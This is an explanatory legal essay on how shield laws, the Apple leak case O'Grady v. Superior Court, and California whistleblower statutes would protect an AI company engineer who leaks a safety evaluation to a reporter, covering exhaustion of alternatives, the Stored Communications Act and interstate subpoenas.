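Newsletter writers are less certain to be protected. A weekly newsletter has a good claim to be a periodical, and a California appeals court took a broad view of online publications when Apple tried to identify its leakers. New York protects a "professional journalist", a definition that a writer with paying subscribers can meet more easily than someone who writes unpaid at weekends. South Dakota expressly requires that the person work for pay, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Reporter's Privilege guide* (2019). Alabama's statute lists only newspapers, radio stations and television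 stations, and a federal appeals court held that "newspaper" does not include a magazine, so a newsletter would be very unlikely to qualify.

Podcasters face the same difficulty with statutes that list technologies. California's law names radio and television, but an independent podcast is not a station and not obviously a periodical. Alaska's law covers newsreels but does not mention the internet. Newer laws handle this better. Idaho's bill included any "digital news outlet", and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Hawaii's legislators added "digital news sites" to theirs. Someone who makes a podcast for a newspaper can avoid the problem by relying on the newspaper's status under the law.

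Independent researchers have weaker protection. Many of the people who follow AI safety most closely publish on their own sites or on forums, and AI company staff may trust them more than they trust reporters. A researcher with no news employer fails most status-based tests, but might pass a functional test if they talked to the source in order to publish what the source said. Some federal courts have let academics use the federal privilege, but an Arizona court refused to apply the Media Subpoena Law to the author of a non-fiction book because the author did not regularly gather and publish news.

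State shield laws sometimes protect advocacy groups. In 1999 a federal court in Colorado held that the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, was a "newsperson" under Colorado's shield law, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. That law covers people who gather information for the publisher of a newspaper or periodical. An AI safety group that publishes a regular bulletin could make a similar argument, but a group that only advises whistleblowers or lobbies legislators would have a much harder time doing so.

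An employee who sends the same evaluation to several people can be identified through whichever of them has the least legal protection. If the employee gives it to a New York Times reporter and a researcher who posts about AI on X, the company can subpoena the researcher instead of the reporter.

### What the laws cover, and how strongly

Some statutes protect only the source's identity, while others also protect the reporter's unpublished notes, recordings and documents. Unpublished material can also reveal who the source is. If a reporter had to hand over an engineer's messages, being allowed to withhold the engineer's name would offer little protection. Alabama's law is narrower still, because it protects a source only if the outlet published or broadcast the information.

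New York's law, section 79-h of the Civil Rights Law, is among the strongest. It gives absolute protection to a confidential source's identity and to any news the reporter received in confidence. Other unpublished news has qualified protection, which a party can overcome by showing that the news is highly material, critical to a claim or defence, and not available elsewhere. Protected evidence is also inadmissible.

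New York's highest court has applied the statute even when the crime under investigation was the leak itself, which is when federal law protects a reporter least. In Matter of Beach v. Shanley (1984), a source had told a television reporter about a sealed grand jury report that recommended removing a sheriff. Leaking the report was a felony, and a second grand jury subpoenaed the reporter to find out who the source was. The court ruled that the subpoenas should have been quashed. It reasoned that the legislature had made no exception for criminal leaks and that judges could not add one, "no matter how heinous the crime". If a New York grand jury suspected the engineer of stealing trade secrets, the reporter could rely on that ruling.

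Washington's statute gives absolute protection to a source's identity but only qualified protection to all other unpublished information, whether or not the reporter received it in confidence. It does not cover physical evidence of a crime.

Alaska's law is much weaker. It says that nobody may compel a reporter to disclose a source, but a judge may lift that protection if keeping the secret would cause a miscarriage of justice, deny someone a fair trial or "be contrary to the public interest". The last exception could cover almost anything. A company could argue that the public has an interest in catching people who leak details of AI systems, and a newspaper could argue that the public has a greater interest in learning about unsafe launches. The statute gives the judge no way to choose between these arguments. The reporter does keep the protection during an appeal.

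| State | AI companies or newsrooms based there | Source's identity | Unpublished material | What can defeat the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Immunity from contempt | Immunity from contempt, even if not confidential | A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial; other penalties if the reporter is a party |
| New York | New York Times, Fox News | Absolute, if confidential | Absolute if confidential, otherwise qualified | For non-confidential news, a strong showing of need |
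| Washington | Microsoft, Amazon | Absolute | Qualified | For unpublished material, a strong showing of need |
| Texas | SpaceX | Qualified in civil cases, with separate criminal rules | Qualified in civil cases, with separate criminal rules | In civil cases, a showing of need |
| Alaska | No leading AI company | Conditional | None | Miscarriage of justice, an unfair trial or the public interest |

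A reporter and source can lose the protection of even an absolute shield law through their earlier conduct. Justia notes that a reporter may waive the protection by revealing the source or part of the confidential information, and that courts may find no protection if the two never agreed on confidentiality. That agreement is especially important in New York, where the law distinguishes confidential news from other news. The engineer should get a promise of confidentiality before handing over the evaluation, preferably in words that neither side can later dispute.

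Some statutes also make exceptions for danger. Idaho's bill gave absolute protection to a source's identity, but it let courts compel disclosure of unpublished material where the law required it in cases involving national security or imminent physical harm. Legislators were presumably thinking of bombs and kidnappings, but an AI company could try to use such an exception if a leaked file described how to make a model help with a biological weapon. Its argument would be much weaker if the file were an evaluation that only recorded the safety team's objection.

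### California's immunity from contempt

California's shield law is the most important one for AI company staff. The legislature passed the first version in 1935, which protected only newspaper employees, and only from having to reveal their sources. In 1974, apparently in response to Branzburg, it extended the protection to unpublished information. Voters put nearly identical words into the state constitution in 1980, as article I, section 2(b), so the legislature can't repeal the protection by itself.

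Both texts bar courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to disclose a source or unpublished information, but neither gives the reporter a right to withhold the information. The California Supreme Court explained the difference in a dispute over a newspaper photographer's pictures of a crash scene. Jerome and Joyce Sortomme had sued Volkswagen over the crash, in which Jerome lost a leg, and Volkswagen subpoenaed the pictures from the Santa Barbara News-Press, which was not part of the lawsuit.

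In *New York Times Co. v. Superior Court (Sortomme)* (1990), Justice Eagleson wrote that the immunity was absolute in a case like this one. Volkswagen could not overcome it by showing how much it needed the pictures, and the trial judge had no reason to inspect them privately. But the shield law protected only against contempt, so Volkswagen could still use an 1872 statute that lets a party recover $500, plus any actual damages, from a witness who disobeys a subpoena. Eagleson thought this hardly mattered, because Volkswagen would have to sue separately to collect and he found only four reported decisions under the statute in 118 years.

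An AI company might have more to gain from such a suit than Volkswagen did. It could argue that the reporter's silence kept it from stopping a leaker who then cost it millions. It would still have to prove that the silence caused the loss, which Eagleson doubted a litigant could often do, and if it won, it would receive damages rather than the leaker's name.

Under this immunity, a reporter can't ask a higher court for relief until a judge has held the reporter in contempt. The court told trial judges to suspend the punishment while a reporter with a plausible argument appeals, so the reporter should not have to wait in jail. Justice Stanley Mosk disagreed with this part of the ruling. He would have let reporters appeal once contempt was imminent, because the law was supposed to spare them the choice between surrendering a source and being found in contempt.

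### When the company sues the newspaper

The limits of California's law matter much more if the reporter or the newspaper is a party to the case. A judge has few ways to pressure an outside witness except contempt, but can impose other penalties on a defendant who disobeys an order to disclose evidence, including judgment for the other side. The shield law does not prevent any of these other penalties, so a newspaper that refused to name the engineer could lose the lawsuit.

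This gives a company a reason to sue the newspaper as well as the unknown leaker. The company would need a real claim, such as libel, and even then the judge might not order disclosure. In Mitchell v. Superior Court (1984), a libel case, the California Supreme Court gave reporters who are parties to a suit a qualified protection separate from the shield law. But courts decide whether that protection applies by weighing competing interests, so the engineer would lose the certainty that makes California's law attractive.

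Courts may also be less sympathetic to a privilege claim when a company attacks how a news organisation got its story. When the Food Lion supermarket chain sued the broadcaster ABC for fraud and trespass over a hidden-camera investigation, a federal court applied the usual test but also wanted to be confident that ABC was not using the privilege to justify illegal conduct, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Media as a party*. A company could make a similar accusation if it believed a reporter had helped the engineer copy files.

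### A criminal defendant's right to a fair trial

In *Delaney*, decided a few months before the Volkswagen case, the California Supreme Court considered a stronger claim to a reporter's evidence. Los Angeles Times reporter Roxana Kopetman and photographer Roberto Bertero were accompanying police in a Long Beach shopping mall when officers searched Sean Delaney's jacket and found brass knuckles. The officers said Delaney had consented to the search, which he denied. If he had not consented, the search was illegal and the case against him would fail. Both journalists could see what happened from where they stood, but they refused to answer questions about it.

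In *Delaney v. Superior Court (Kopetman)*, Justice Eagleson (1990) first read California's shield law broadly. The law protects "any unpublished information", including what a reporter sees in a public place and does not promise to keep secret. It would have covered Branzburg's eyewitness observations, which Kentucky's courts had refused to protect under a law limited to sources.

But a state law, even one in a state constitution, can't take away a defendant's federal right to a fair trial. The defendant must first show a reasonable possibility that the information will materially assist the defence. It need not be likely to win an acquittal. Evidence that discredits a prosecution witness or reduces the seriousness of the offence may be enough, though speculation is not. The judge then weighs four matters:

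- whether the information is confidential, or so sensitive that disclosing it would make future reporting harder
- whether disclosure would in fact damage the interests the shield law protects
- how important the information is to the defence
- whether the defendant could get it elsewhere

If the reporter has a plausible claim of confidentiality, the judge must hear the testimony in private before deciding. In *Delaney* all four considerations favoured disclosure. There was no secret to protect, Delaney and the police both wanted the journalists to testify, and the case depended on what they had seen. The court ruled that they had to answer.

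A confidential source would be more likely to stay anonymous under this test, but not in every case. Suppose state prosecutors charged one of the engineer's colleagues with stealing the evaluation. The colleague, who is innocent, could ask the court to make the reporter say who really supplied it. The name would be central to the defence, and only the reporter and the engineer would be sure to know it. The court would probably order the reporter to answer despite the shield law, and it is hard to argue that it shouldn't.

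Prosecutors do not have the same right. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the California Supreme Court later refused to let a prosecutor obtain the unbroadcast parts of a television station's jailhouse interview. The prosecutor had claimed a constitutional right to the evidence that could override the immunity. In a California state court, the accused may therefore be able to obtain a source's name when prosecutors can't.

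### When the source and the reporter are in different states

The engineer and the company are in California, but the reporter works in New York. New York's highest court considered a similar case, involving a New York reporter and a Colorado prosecution, after James Holmes killed twelve people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in July 2012. Holmes had mailed a notebook to a psychiatrist before the attack, and a Colorado judge ordered the police and the lawyers not to reveal anything about it. The same day, Jana Winter, a Fox News reporter based in New York, described the notebook's contents in an online story, citing two unnamed law enforcement sources.

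Holmes's lawyers wanted to find and punish the leakers. They questioned 14 officers who had handled the notebook or known about it, and all of them denied under oath talking to Winter. The Colorado judge concluded that only Winter could supply the names, and added that somebody might have committed perjury.

AI company staff could be in the same position as the officers in a civil suit, because the exhaustion requirement gives the company's lawyers a reason to question them under oath before seeking the source's name from the journalist. A shield law does not protect an engineer who must then either admit to being the source or lie.

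Colorado needed a New York court to order Winter to appear. All 50 states have adopted a procedure for summoning witnesses from other states in criminal cases. A court in the state that wants the witness certifies that the testimony is material, and a court where the witness lives decides whether to issue a subpoena. The second court normally leaves questions of privilege to the first. Two lower courts in New York followed that rule and ordered Winter to go to Colorado, where a judge would have balanced her interests against Holmes's.

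The Court of Appeals reversed the lower courts. Judge Graffeo wrote in *Matter of Holmes v Winter* (2013) that protecting confidential sources was so central to New York's public policy that its courts should not send a reporter to a state where she would probably have to name them or face contempt. It did not matter where Winter was when she talked to her sources. The majority reasoned, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News, that New York journalists should not have to look up another state's law before making "a binding promise of confidentiality".

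Judge Robert Smith dissented in *Holmes v. Winter*. He agreed that New York's policy could justify refusing a subpoena in some cases, but Winter had conceded that she was in Colorado when she spoke to her sources there, and he did not think a New York statute applied to conversations held entirely in another state. His objection has some force because Colorado had its own shield law, and officers bound by a Colorado judge's order would have little ground to object if Colorado's rules decided whether they stayed anonymous.

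The majority's rule helps the engineer considerably, because a New York reporter could rely on New York's absolute protection even after flying to San Francisco to collect the evaluation. The rule prevents a New York court from ordering the reporter to testify in another state, but it does not bind that state's courts if the reporter goes there and receives a subpoena. The ruling also concerned a procedure for criminal cases. A company with a civil suit in California would use a different procedure, but it would still need a New York court to enforce its demand against a reporter who stayed in New York, and that court would probably give weight to the same policy.

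Her home state's law protected Winter. A reporter in Boston could not ask a Massachusetts court to uphold a policy that the state's legislature had never adopted. The reporter's location may therefore matter as much to a potential source as the newspaper's reputation.

### The source cannot invoke the shield

None of the statutes described here lets a source invoke the protection. Hawaii's legislators made this explicit by adding a clause to their bill that gives the privilege to journalists, not to their sources.

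This is unusual for a legal privilege. In a paper for the American Constitution Society, law professor Geoffrey Stone pointed out that a privilege normally belongs to the person whom society wants to encourage to speak. A client, for example, can require a lawyer to stay silent or allow the lawyer to speak. By that logic, the privilege should belong to the source. Koningisor cites RonNell Andersen Jones, who would base it on the source's own First Amendment right to speak anonymously. Giving the privilege to the source would also make it less important to decide who is a journalist. Legislatures have not adopted this approach, perhaps because news organisations are the ones that lobby for shield laws.

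Alaska's shield law comes closest to giving sources a say in whether they are named. Once a reporter or news organisation has successfully refused to name a source, it may not later try to prove who the source was, for instance to defend itself against a libel claim, unless the source consents in writing or in open court. But the rule applies only after the reporter has claimed the privilege, and the source can't make the reporter do that.

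Apart from the shield laws, a source may be able to sue over a broken promise of confidentiality. In Cohen v. Cowles Media Co. (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not prevent such suits. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that they rest on a doctrine similar to breach of contract. The risk of paying damages gives a newspaper another reason to keep its word, but the engineer could sue only after the company already had the name.

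## Apple's attempt to unmask its leakers

The closest precedent for the engineer's case is the California Court of Appeal's *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Apple sued the unknown people who had leaked an internal presentation about an unreleased product to two websites. To identify them, it used the lawsuit to seek records from the sites and from an email provider. A trial judge allowed this, but three appeal judges unanimously stopped it.

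### The Asteroid leak

In November 2004, PowerPage and Apple Insider, two news sites about Macintosh computers, published several articles on Asteroid, the code name for a small box that would connect a guitar or microphone to a Macintosh for recording with Apple's GarageBand software. The articles described its features, likely price and planned launch. One drawing on PowerPage looked identical to a picture in an Apple slide presentation, except that it carried the site's address and lacked Apple's confidentiality caption.

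Jason O'Grady ran PowerPage from Pennsylvania with eight other editors and reporters, and the site had about 300,000 visits a month. Apple Insider, whose main editor used the pseudonym Kasper Jade, had 438,000 visitors in July 2004. Both men told the court they had relied on confidential sources.

On 8 December a lawyer for Apple emailed O'Grady, telling him to take the articles down and reveal his sources. Five days later Apple sued 25 unnamed defendants over the theft of its trade secrets. The next day a judge let Apple subpoena the sites for documents that might identify the leakers.

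Apple never served those subpoenas on the publishers, apparently because it found an easier route. O'Grady was ready to fight for his sources, but Karl Kraft, whose company Nfox hosted PowerPage's email, contacted one of Apple's lawyers after seeing news reports about the lawsuit. He said that many messages in the account contained the word "Asteroid". The appeal judges later pointed out that one of them was presumably the lawyer's own demand to O'Grady. Kraft promised to forward copies, though no one had ordered him to. When he didn't send them, Apple subpoenaed him and Nfox.

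O'Grady, Jade and Monish Bhatia, who hosted Apple Insider, asked the trial court for a protective order to block the subpoenas to Nfox and any later ones to themselves.

### Apple's case, and the judge who accepted it

Judge James Kleinberg refused the order in March 2005. In the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Order After Hearing* (2005), he assumed that the publishers were journalists but held that this didn't protect them, because reporters and their sources have no licence to break the criminal law. He compared the leaked information to a stolen laptop and the publishers to a fence, someone who passes on stolen goods. He was satisfied that Apple had investigated thoroughly, and he called questioning its own employees under oath an "unusual step".

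Kleinberg also asked what good the articles had done. When the publishers replied that people were very interested in Apple, he answered that "an interested public is not the same as the public interest". He contrasted the leak with the work of "the whistleblower who discloses a health, safety, or welfare hazard affecting all". So although Kleinberg ruled for Apple, he thought a leak like the engineer's was different. He did not say that a reporter who published one could keep the source secret.

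When the publishers appealed, Apple defended the ruling with three main arguments. The first was that publishing trade secrets is not newsgathering. Apple said O'Grady had copied its slides word for word without any editorial judgement, and that people who post information on websites do not belong to a profession with ethical standards. It argued that if the law protected them, anyone with a computer could claim to be a journalist and hide their misconduct.

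Apple also argued that the sources had broken the law. Everyone with access to the Asteroid slides had signed a confidentiality agreement. Nobody would have doubted Apple's right to identify the leaker if the slides had gone straight to a competitor, and Apple argued that sending them through a website should not change that. It relied on United Liquor Co. v. Gard (1980), in which someone at the federal tax agency had apparently given a reporter information from a company's tax returns. A federal court in Arizona held that the reporter's privilege did not stop the company from identifying the source, even though the reporter was not a party to the case. This is Apple's best argument, and an AI company could use it against the engineer almost unchanged, because the engineer also signed a confidentiality agreement.

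Apple's remaining argument was that the public gained nothing from learning its product plans. It said the plans were valuable because they were secret, and that the leak gave competitors a head start and took away Apple's control over the timing of the launch. Apple argued that public curiosity about a rich person's finances would not justify stealing and publishing the person's tax returns.

An AI company would have trouble reusing this argument. Apple stressed that its secrets had nothing to do with "abuse of power, corporate malfeasance" or anything else the public arguably had a right to know. It also accepted that the press may need to protect sources from retaliation when it investigates criminal or unethical conduct. The engineer's employer would have to show that a dispute over whether a launch was safe was closer to a product plan than to misconduct.

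### Why Apple could not have the emails

The appeal judges first considered the subpoenas to Nfox and Kraft. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, forbids companies that provide email to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages, except in situations listed in the Act. These include disclosures with the consent of a party to the message and disclosures under some criminal and administrative subpoenas, but not disclosures under subpoenas in civil lawsuits.

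Apple made several arguments for enforcing the subpoena anyway. The Act lets a provider disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, and Apple said that Nfox would be doing so because it risked punishment if it disobeyed the subpoena. Presiding Justice Rushing, who wrote the opinion, found this circular, because a court can punish a provider for disobeying a subpoena only if the subpoena is valid, and a subpoena that requires a breach of the Act is not valid. Apple also said that Congress had meant to restrict only government searches. But a Senate report on the bill had also mentioned wrongful use of messages by "unauthorized private parties", and Congress had written exceptions when it wanted them.

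Rushing added that the result was not unfair to Apple. If an employee had printed the slides and handed them to O'Grady, Apple could have subpoenaed only the people involved. Email left a copy with a third party, and Congress could reasonably decide that civil litigants should not benefit from that.

The biotechnology company Genentech, which supported Apple, suggested that Nfox could name the senders without handing over their messages. The court disagreed, because a list of people who had written to PowerPage about Asteroid would reveal what their messages were about. It compared this to asking a doctor for the names of all patients with a particular illness.

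This part of the ruling would protect the emails between the engineer and the reporter while an outside provider holds them, but it leaves several gaps. Providers may disclose records about their customers, as opposed to the contents of messages. If the engineer posted the evaluation anonymously on a forum, the company could try to subpoena the account holder's name, as plaintiffs often do in online defamation cases. The court also thought that a judge could probably make a party to a lawsuit consent to disclosure. A company that already suspected the engineer could therefore sue and ask the judge to order the engineer to release the messages. The Act also would not stop the company from searching its own email servers, as Apple did.

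Later cases have put even the basic rule in doubt. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that social media companies could give criminal defendants posts that users had made public, but not restricted messages, which At the Lectern's *Based on an issue not raised by the parties* (2018) called "another story". That distinction still protected a private message to a reporter. In 2024, however, a different district of the California Court of Appeal ruled in *Snap v. Superior Court* that the Act's limits on disclosure do not apply to Meta and Snap, because they access their customers' data for their own business purposes. The case concerned Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for his brother's murder.

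Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected that the ruling broke with nearly 40 years of precedent and would remove protection from users of many similar services (EFF and CDT, 2024). EFF had helped to represent the publishers against Apple. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) took the opposite side. Its *Snap v. Pina* argues that the Act does not give providers an unqualified right to withhold evidence. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and the parties had finished their briefs by January 2025, according to *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a summary by the law firm GMSR.

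The appeal court's reasoning in the Snap case depends on what the provider does with its customers' data, not on the purpose of the subpoena. It could therefore help a company trying to find a leaker, even though Pina had a far more sympathetic reason: he needed evidence to defend himself against a murder charge. If that reasoning prevails, a company could argue that the Act does not cover a reporter's messages on any service that uses their contents commercially. The reporter would then have to rely on the other two grounds in O'Grady, which the Snap case does not affect.

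### Whether a website is a periodical

The second ground was California's shield law, which protects people who work for a "newspaper, magazine, or other periodical publication" from contempt. Apple argued the publishers did not qualify because they were not engaged in legitimate journalism. The court declined to define legitimate journalism, saying it could think of "no workable test or principle" for distinguishing it from illegitimate journalism. It was enough for the court that the publishers had gathered information and given it to readers who wanted it.

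Copying the slides made no difference either. Rushing wrote that editors used to summarise documents partly because they were short of space, and that a website can publish them in full. Choosing to let readers see the original is an editorial decision. A newspaper that published the engineer's full evaluation should therefore have the same protection as one that described it in an article.

The court found it harder to decide whether the sites were "periodical publications", since they posted each article when it was ready and had no regular issues. It noted that the New Yorker doesn't appear every week of the year either, and it looked to the purpose of the law. When the legislature added the phrase in 1974, a committee report said that newsletters would clearly qualify. The court concluded that the phrase probably covered all ongoing, recurring news publications, but not one-off works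 such as books, pamphlets and flyers.

The ruling is more helpful to a reporter who runs an AI newsletter than to a researcher who publishes a single long report based on a leaked evaluation. People who post on other people's sites may also have weaker protection. The court contrasted the publishers with "a casual visitor to an open forum", whose posts might not count as publishing news. Samuels (2006) warned in *Publishers Score "Hat Trick" Against Apple* that some early reactions overlooked this distinction and treated the ruling as protection for every casual blogger.

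Apple had also argued that the publishers were complaining too early, because it had not served subpoenas on them. The court disagreed because Apple had asked for permission to serve them and had never given that permission up. A reporter in the engineer's case might therefore get a ruling before receiving a subpoena, if the company already had a judge's permission to send one. O'Grady published from Pennsylvania, but California's shield law protected him because Apple had sued in California. A New York reporter could ask for the same protection if the company sued there.

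### The five Mitchell factors

The shield law prevented a judge from punishing the publishers for contempt. The third ground went further and barred Apple from seeking their sources at all, at least on the evidence it had presented. It was the qualified privilege from Mitchell v. Superior Court, which arose when the Synanon Church sued Reader's Digest and several others, including David and Cathy Mitchell. Broussard, the acting chief justice, noted that the court had never before decided whether journalists had such a privilege in civil cases. The court based it on the protections for the press in the federal and state constitutions, and told judges to weigh five factors:

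- what kind of lawsuit it is, and whether the reporter is a party
- whether the information goes to the heart of the plaintiff's claim
- whether the plaintiff has exhausted other ways of getting it
- how important it is to protect confidentiality in this case
- whether the plaintiff has presented a plausible case on the merits

Kleinberg had found that all five factors favoured Apple, and the appeal judges agreed with him about two. The leaker's identity was plainly central to a lawsuit against the leaker, although O'Grady and Jade might not have known who their sources were. Apple had also shown that somebody had probably broken a duty to keep a trade secret. An AI company would do as well on the first point, but perhaps less well on the second if the engineer disputed that the evaluation was a trade secret.

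The appeal judges disagreed with Kleinberg about whether to treat the publishers as parties. Apple suggested that the publishers might be among its unnamed defendants. Rushing answered that Apple knew who O'Grady was and had chosen not to sue him, so it could not claim the advantages of having sued him. He also worried that employers might sue fictitious defendants to find out which employees to discipline, with no intention of taking the case any further. He called it a "gross impropriety" to use the courts as "a tool and adjunct of an employer's personnel department".

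The New York newspaper would have the same advantage as long as the company did not sue it. The engineer could also benefit from Rushing's warning if the company seemed to want the name only to fire somebody. But that would be hard to prove, since the company could say it intended to claim damages once it knew whom to sue.

### How exhaustion sends the company to its own staff

Apple lost mainly because it had not tried hard enough to find the leaker itself. Its investigators had identified 29 employees who knew about the slides: the person who made them, 25 people who received copies from him, and three others who had seen or heard about them another way. They interviewed all 29, who denied passing the information on. They also searched Apple's email servers and checked who had opened a copy of the slides on a secure server.

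Apple had not questioned any of the 29 employees under oath. It said that this was unnecessary, because employees who lied to the investigators would lose their jobs. Rushing pointed out that an employee who confessed would also lose their job, so the threat gave the leaker no reason to tell the truth. Lying under oath is a crime, which gives people a stronger reason to be honest. A leaker might refuse to answer for fear of self-incrimination, but the refusal would give Apple "an extremely valuable investigative lead, to say the least".

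The court listed other gaps in Apple's investigation. Apple had not said whether its computer logs would show that somebody had printed the slides, copied them to a disc or sent them through a personal email account. It had not contacted the two illustrators the sites credited by name. At the hearing, its lawyer suggested that an outsider might have hacked the network, but Apple had not investigated that. The publishers' lawyers had found some of these gaps by getting the investigators' statements unsealed. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court orders documents unsealed in Apple trade secret case* (2005), the investigators did not claim to have checked phone records or searched employees' individual work computers.

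Genentech complained that companies should not have to "traumatize the workforce" to protect their secrets. Rushing replied that nobody was forcing Apple to do anything. Apple could decide how much to inconvenience innocent employees, but it could not avoid that choice by shifting the burden onto journalists, whose constitutional rights were at stake.

The ruling protects the reporter but puts the engineer at greater risk. A company that followed it would check who had opened, printed or copied the evaluation, examine work computers, and then ask a judge for permission to question the likely suspects under oath.

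How long a company needs to investigate a leak internally depends heavily on how many people had access to the material. Detailed safety evaluations may reach only a handful of people before a launch. If eight people had seen the leaked evaluation, the company could question all of them in a few days and would then have a much better claim than Apple did to have exhausted the alternatives. The court in Apple's case cited earlier cases suggesting that even 60 or 65 depositions might not be too many to require, so a court would be unlikely to excuse a company from conducting eight. If hundreds of employees could read the evaluation on an internal page, questioning everyone would be expensive and disruptive, and the reporter could argue for much longer that the company had more to do.

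If all eight people denied under oath that they were the source, the company could go back to the judge. The reporter would then have to rely mostly on the importance of keeping this source secret.

### Trade secrets and the public interest

Under Mitchell, a judge may protect a source even when the plaintiff has no other way to learn the name, if the story concerns a matter of great public importance and the source faces a substantial risk of harm. The engineer has a good argument that both conditions are met, since the launch could affect anyone who uses the system and the engineer's job and unvested equity are at risk.

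The court's comments on trade secrets also help. The California Court of Appeal refused to accept, as a general rule, Apple's argument that the public has no right to know a company's trade secrets, because companies sometimes have secret practices that threaten "the welfare of a whole industry, sector, or community". Calling such a practice confidential does not make it less important to the public, and disclosing it in time might prevent harm to thousands of people. The court recognised that trade secret law serves the public too, but thought that in principle this statutory protection should give way to the constitutional right to share information when the two could not be reconciled.

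Asteroid less obviously deserved this treatment. The court suggested that cheap recording equipment might help the next Bob Dylan or Woody Guthrie reach an audience, and that any move by Apple into a new area of expression was newsworthy. It said it was mainly illustrating the danger of judges deciding which technological disclosures count as news. Still, if a box for recording guitars is important enough, almost anything a large technology company does would be too, and another judge might find Kleinberg's distinction between interest and importance more sensible. The engineer would fare better than O'Grady before such a judge, because the safety evaluation also passes Kleinberg's test.

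A journalist who publishes an AI leak may have a weaker claim to protection than those who published the Asteroid leak if the AI leak contains dangerous technical detail. Genentech had compared the Asteroid articles to the code in DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner (2003), which let people get around the copy protection on DVDs. The California Supreme Court held in that case that a judge could, on a proper showing, forbid a website to publish the code. Rushing answered that nothing in the Asteroid articles would help anyone build a competing product. He compared the code to a miller's secret recipe for a breakfast cereal, and the articles to the news that the miller was about to launch a new cereal.

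The fact that a launch went ahead over an objection is closer to the news about the cereal. But a safety evaluation may also list the prompts that got a model to ignore its safeguards, or record the model's exact words about making a pathogen. Those passages share the most damaging feature of the DVD code, which is that they tell readers how to get past a protection, and they could harm the public as well as the company. Samuels thought that a court might weigh the factors differently if the secret were more valuable than Asteroid, and it could also do so if the secret were more dangerous.

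The newspaper can reduce this problem by publishing the finding without the prompts. Rushing judged the Asteroid leak largely by what the articles revealed, so leaving out the prompts should help the reporter. It would help the engineer less if the company later argued that the leak consisted of everything in the file, including what the newspaper never printed. An engineer who removed the prompts before sending the evaluation would be in a stronger position whether the leak was judged by the article or by the whole file.

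### How much weight the decision carries

O'Grady is a published decision of an intermediate state court. Trial judges in California have to follow it unless another district of the Court of Appeal has disagreed, and the California Supreme Court could overrule it. Courts in other states can treat it as persuasive or ignore it. It is still very useful to sources at AI companies, since many of those companies are based in California and would probably sue there.

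The ruling on the constitutional privilege is also narrower than its language suggests. The court said that Apple's failure to exhaust its alternatives was "dispositive" on the evidence it had, so it did not need its remarks about trade secrets and the public interest to reach the result. A later court could follow the decision on exhaustion and take a more limited view of the rest. The court also did not say that Apple could never learn who its leakers were. O'Grady did not have to decide whether a company could compel disclosure after questioning its staff under oath and properly examining its logs.

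The court also left open what would happen if the leak were a crime. Kleinberg had relied repeatedly on the idea that somebody stole Apple's secrets. The appeal judges noted that Apple had never shown how the facts met the definition of criminal theft, which requires a particular intent, and they treated the leak only as a civil wrong. A company with better evidence, for example that an employee had copied thousands of files and offered some to a competitor, could argue that O'Grady does not apply. It could also point to United Liquor, where the federal court saw the source's illegal conduct as a reason to refuse protection.

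The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result to O'Grady's in Goodwin v. United Kingdom (1996), but it relied much less on how hard the company had tried to find the leaker itself. William Goodwin, a trainee journalist on a British trade magazine, had learned from a source that a company, Tetra, was in financial difficulty. The information apparently came from a missing copy of a confidential corporate plan. English courts stopped the magazine from publishing it, ordered Goodwin to identify the source, and fined him £5,000 when he refused. The European court ruled in his favour by eleven votes to seven. It held that forcing a journalist to name a source requires an overriding public interest, and that Tetra's wish to unmask a disloyal employee and recover damages was not enough, particularly since the ban on publication had already prevented most of the harm. The judgment has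 no force in the United States, but British courts have to take it into account, so it would matter to someone who leaked from an AI company's London office to a British newspaper.

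## Whistleblower laws and the question of going to the press

Apple's leakers stayed anonymous because Apple had not questioned its staff under oath. If it had, and a leaker had confessed, no journalist's privilege would have protected that person's job. A whistleblower statute, by contrast, forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected disclosure, even if the employer learns who made it.

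### The case for protecting the worker

Geoffrey Stone's point about who should hold a privilege is also a good argument for protecting the worker directly. A shield law doesn't help once the company has the engineer's name, but a whistleblower statute applies however the company got it, whether from a computer log, a colleague or the engineer's own admission.

Whistleblower laws also let people speak openly. An investigator can ask a named engineer how the company ran the evaluation and who overruled the safety team, whereas readers of an anonymous story have to trust the reporter. These laws also avoid the problem White raised of deciding who is a journalist, because an employment relationship is much easier to define.

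Supporters add that insiders find things other people miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a figure that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is a poor match for AI safety, where people may disagree about whether anything is wrong, but insiders still have an advantage because few people outside an AI company know enough about its systems to notice a problem.

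The main weakness of whistleblower laws is that retaliation is hard to prove, because a company rarely admits it fired someone for raising a concern. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. She denies the discrimination. A statute can make such disputes easier for workers to win, but they have usually lost their jobs by then.

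The other weakness, which matters more to somebody thinking of calling a reporter, is that whistleblower laws protect disclosures only to the recipients legislators have chosen. The laws most relevant to AI company staff cover disclosures to officials and to the company itself, but not to the press.

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. The law lists the people an employee may tell as a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and it does not include newspapers.

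The engineer would therefore need to identify a law that the launch may have broken. The section also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A separate federal immunity covers some confidential reports of suspected crimes to officials, but not a leak to a newspaper.

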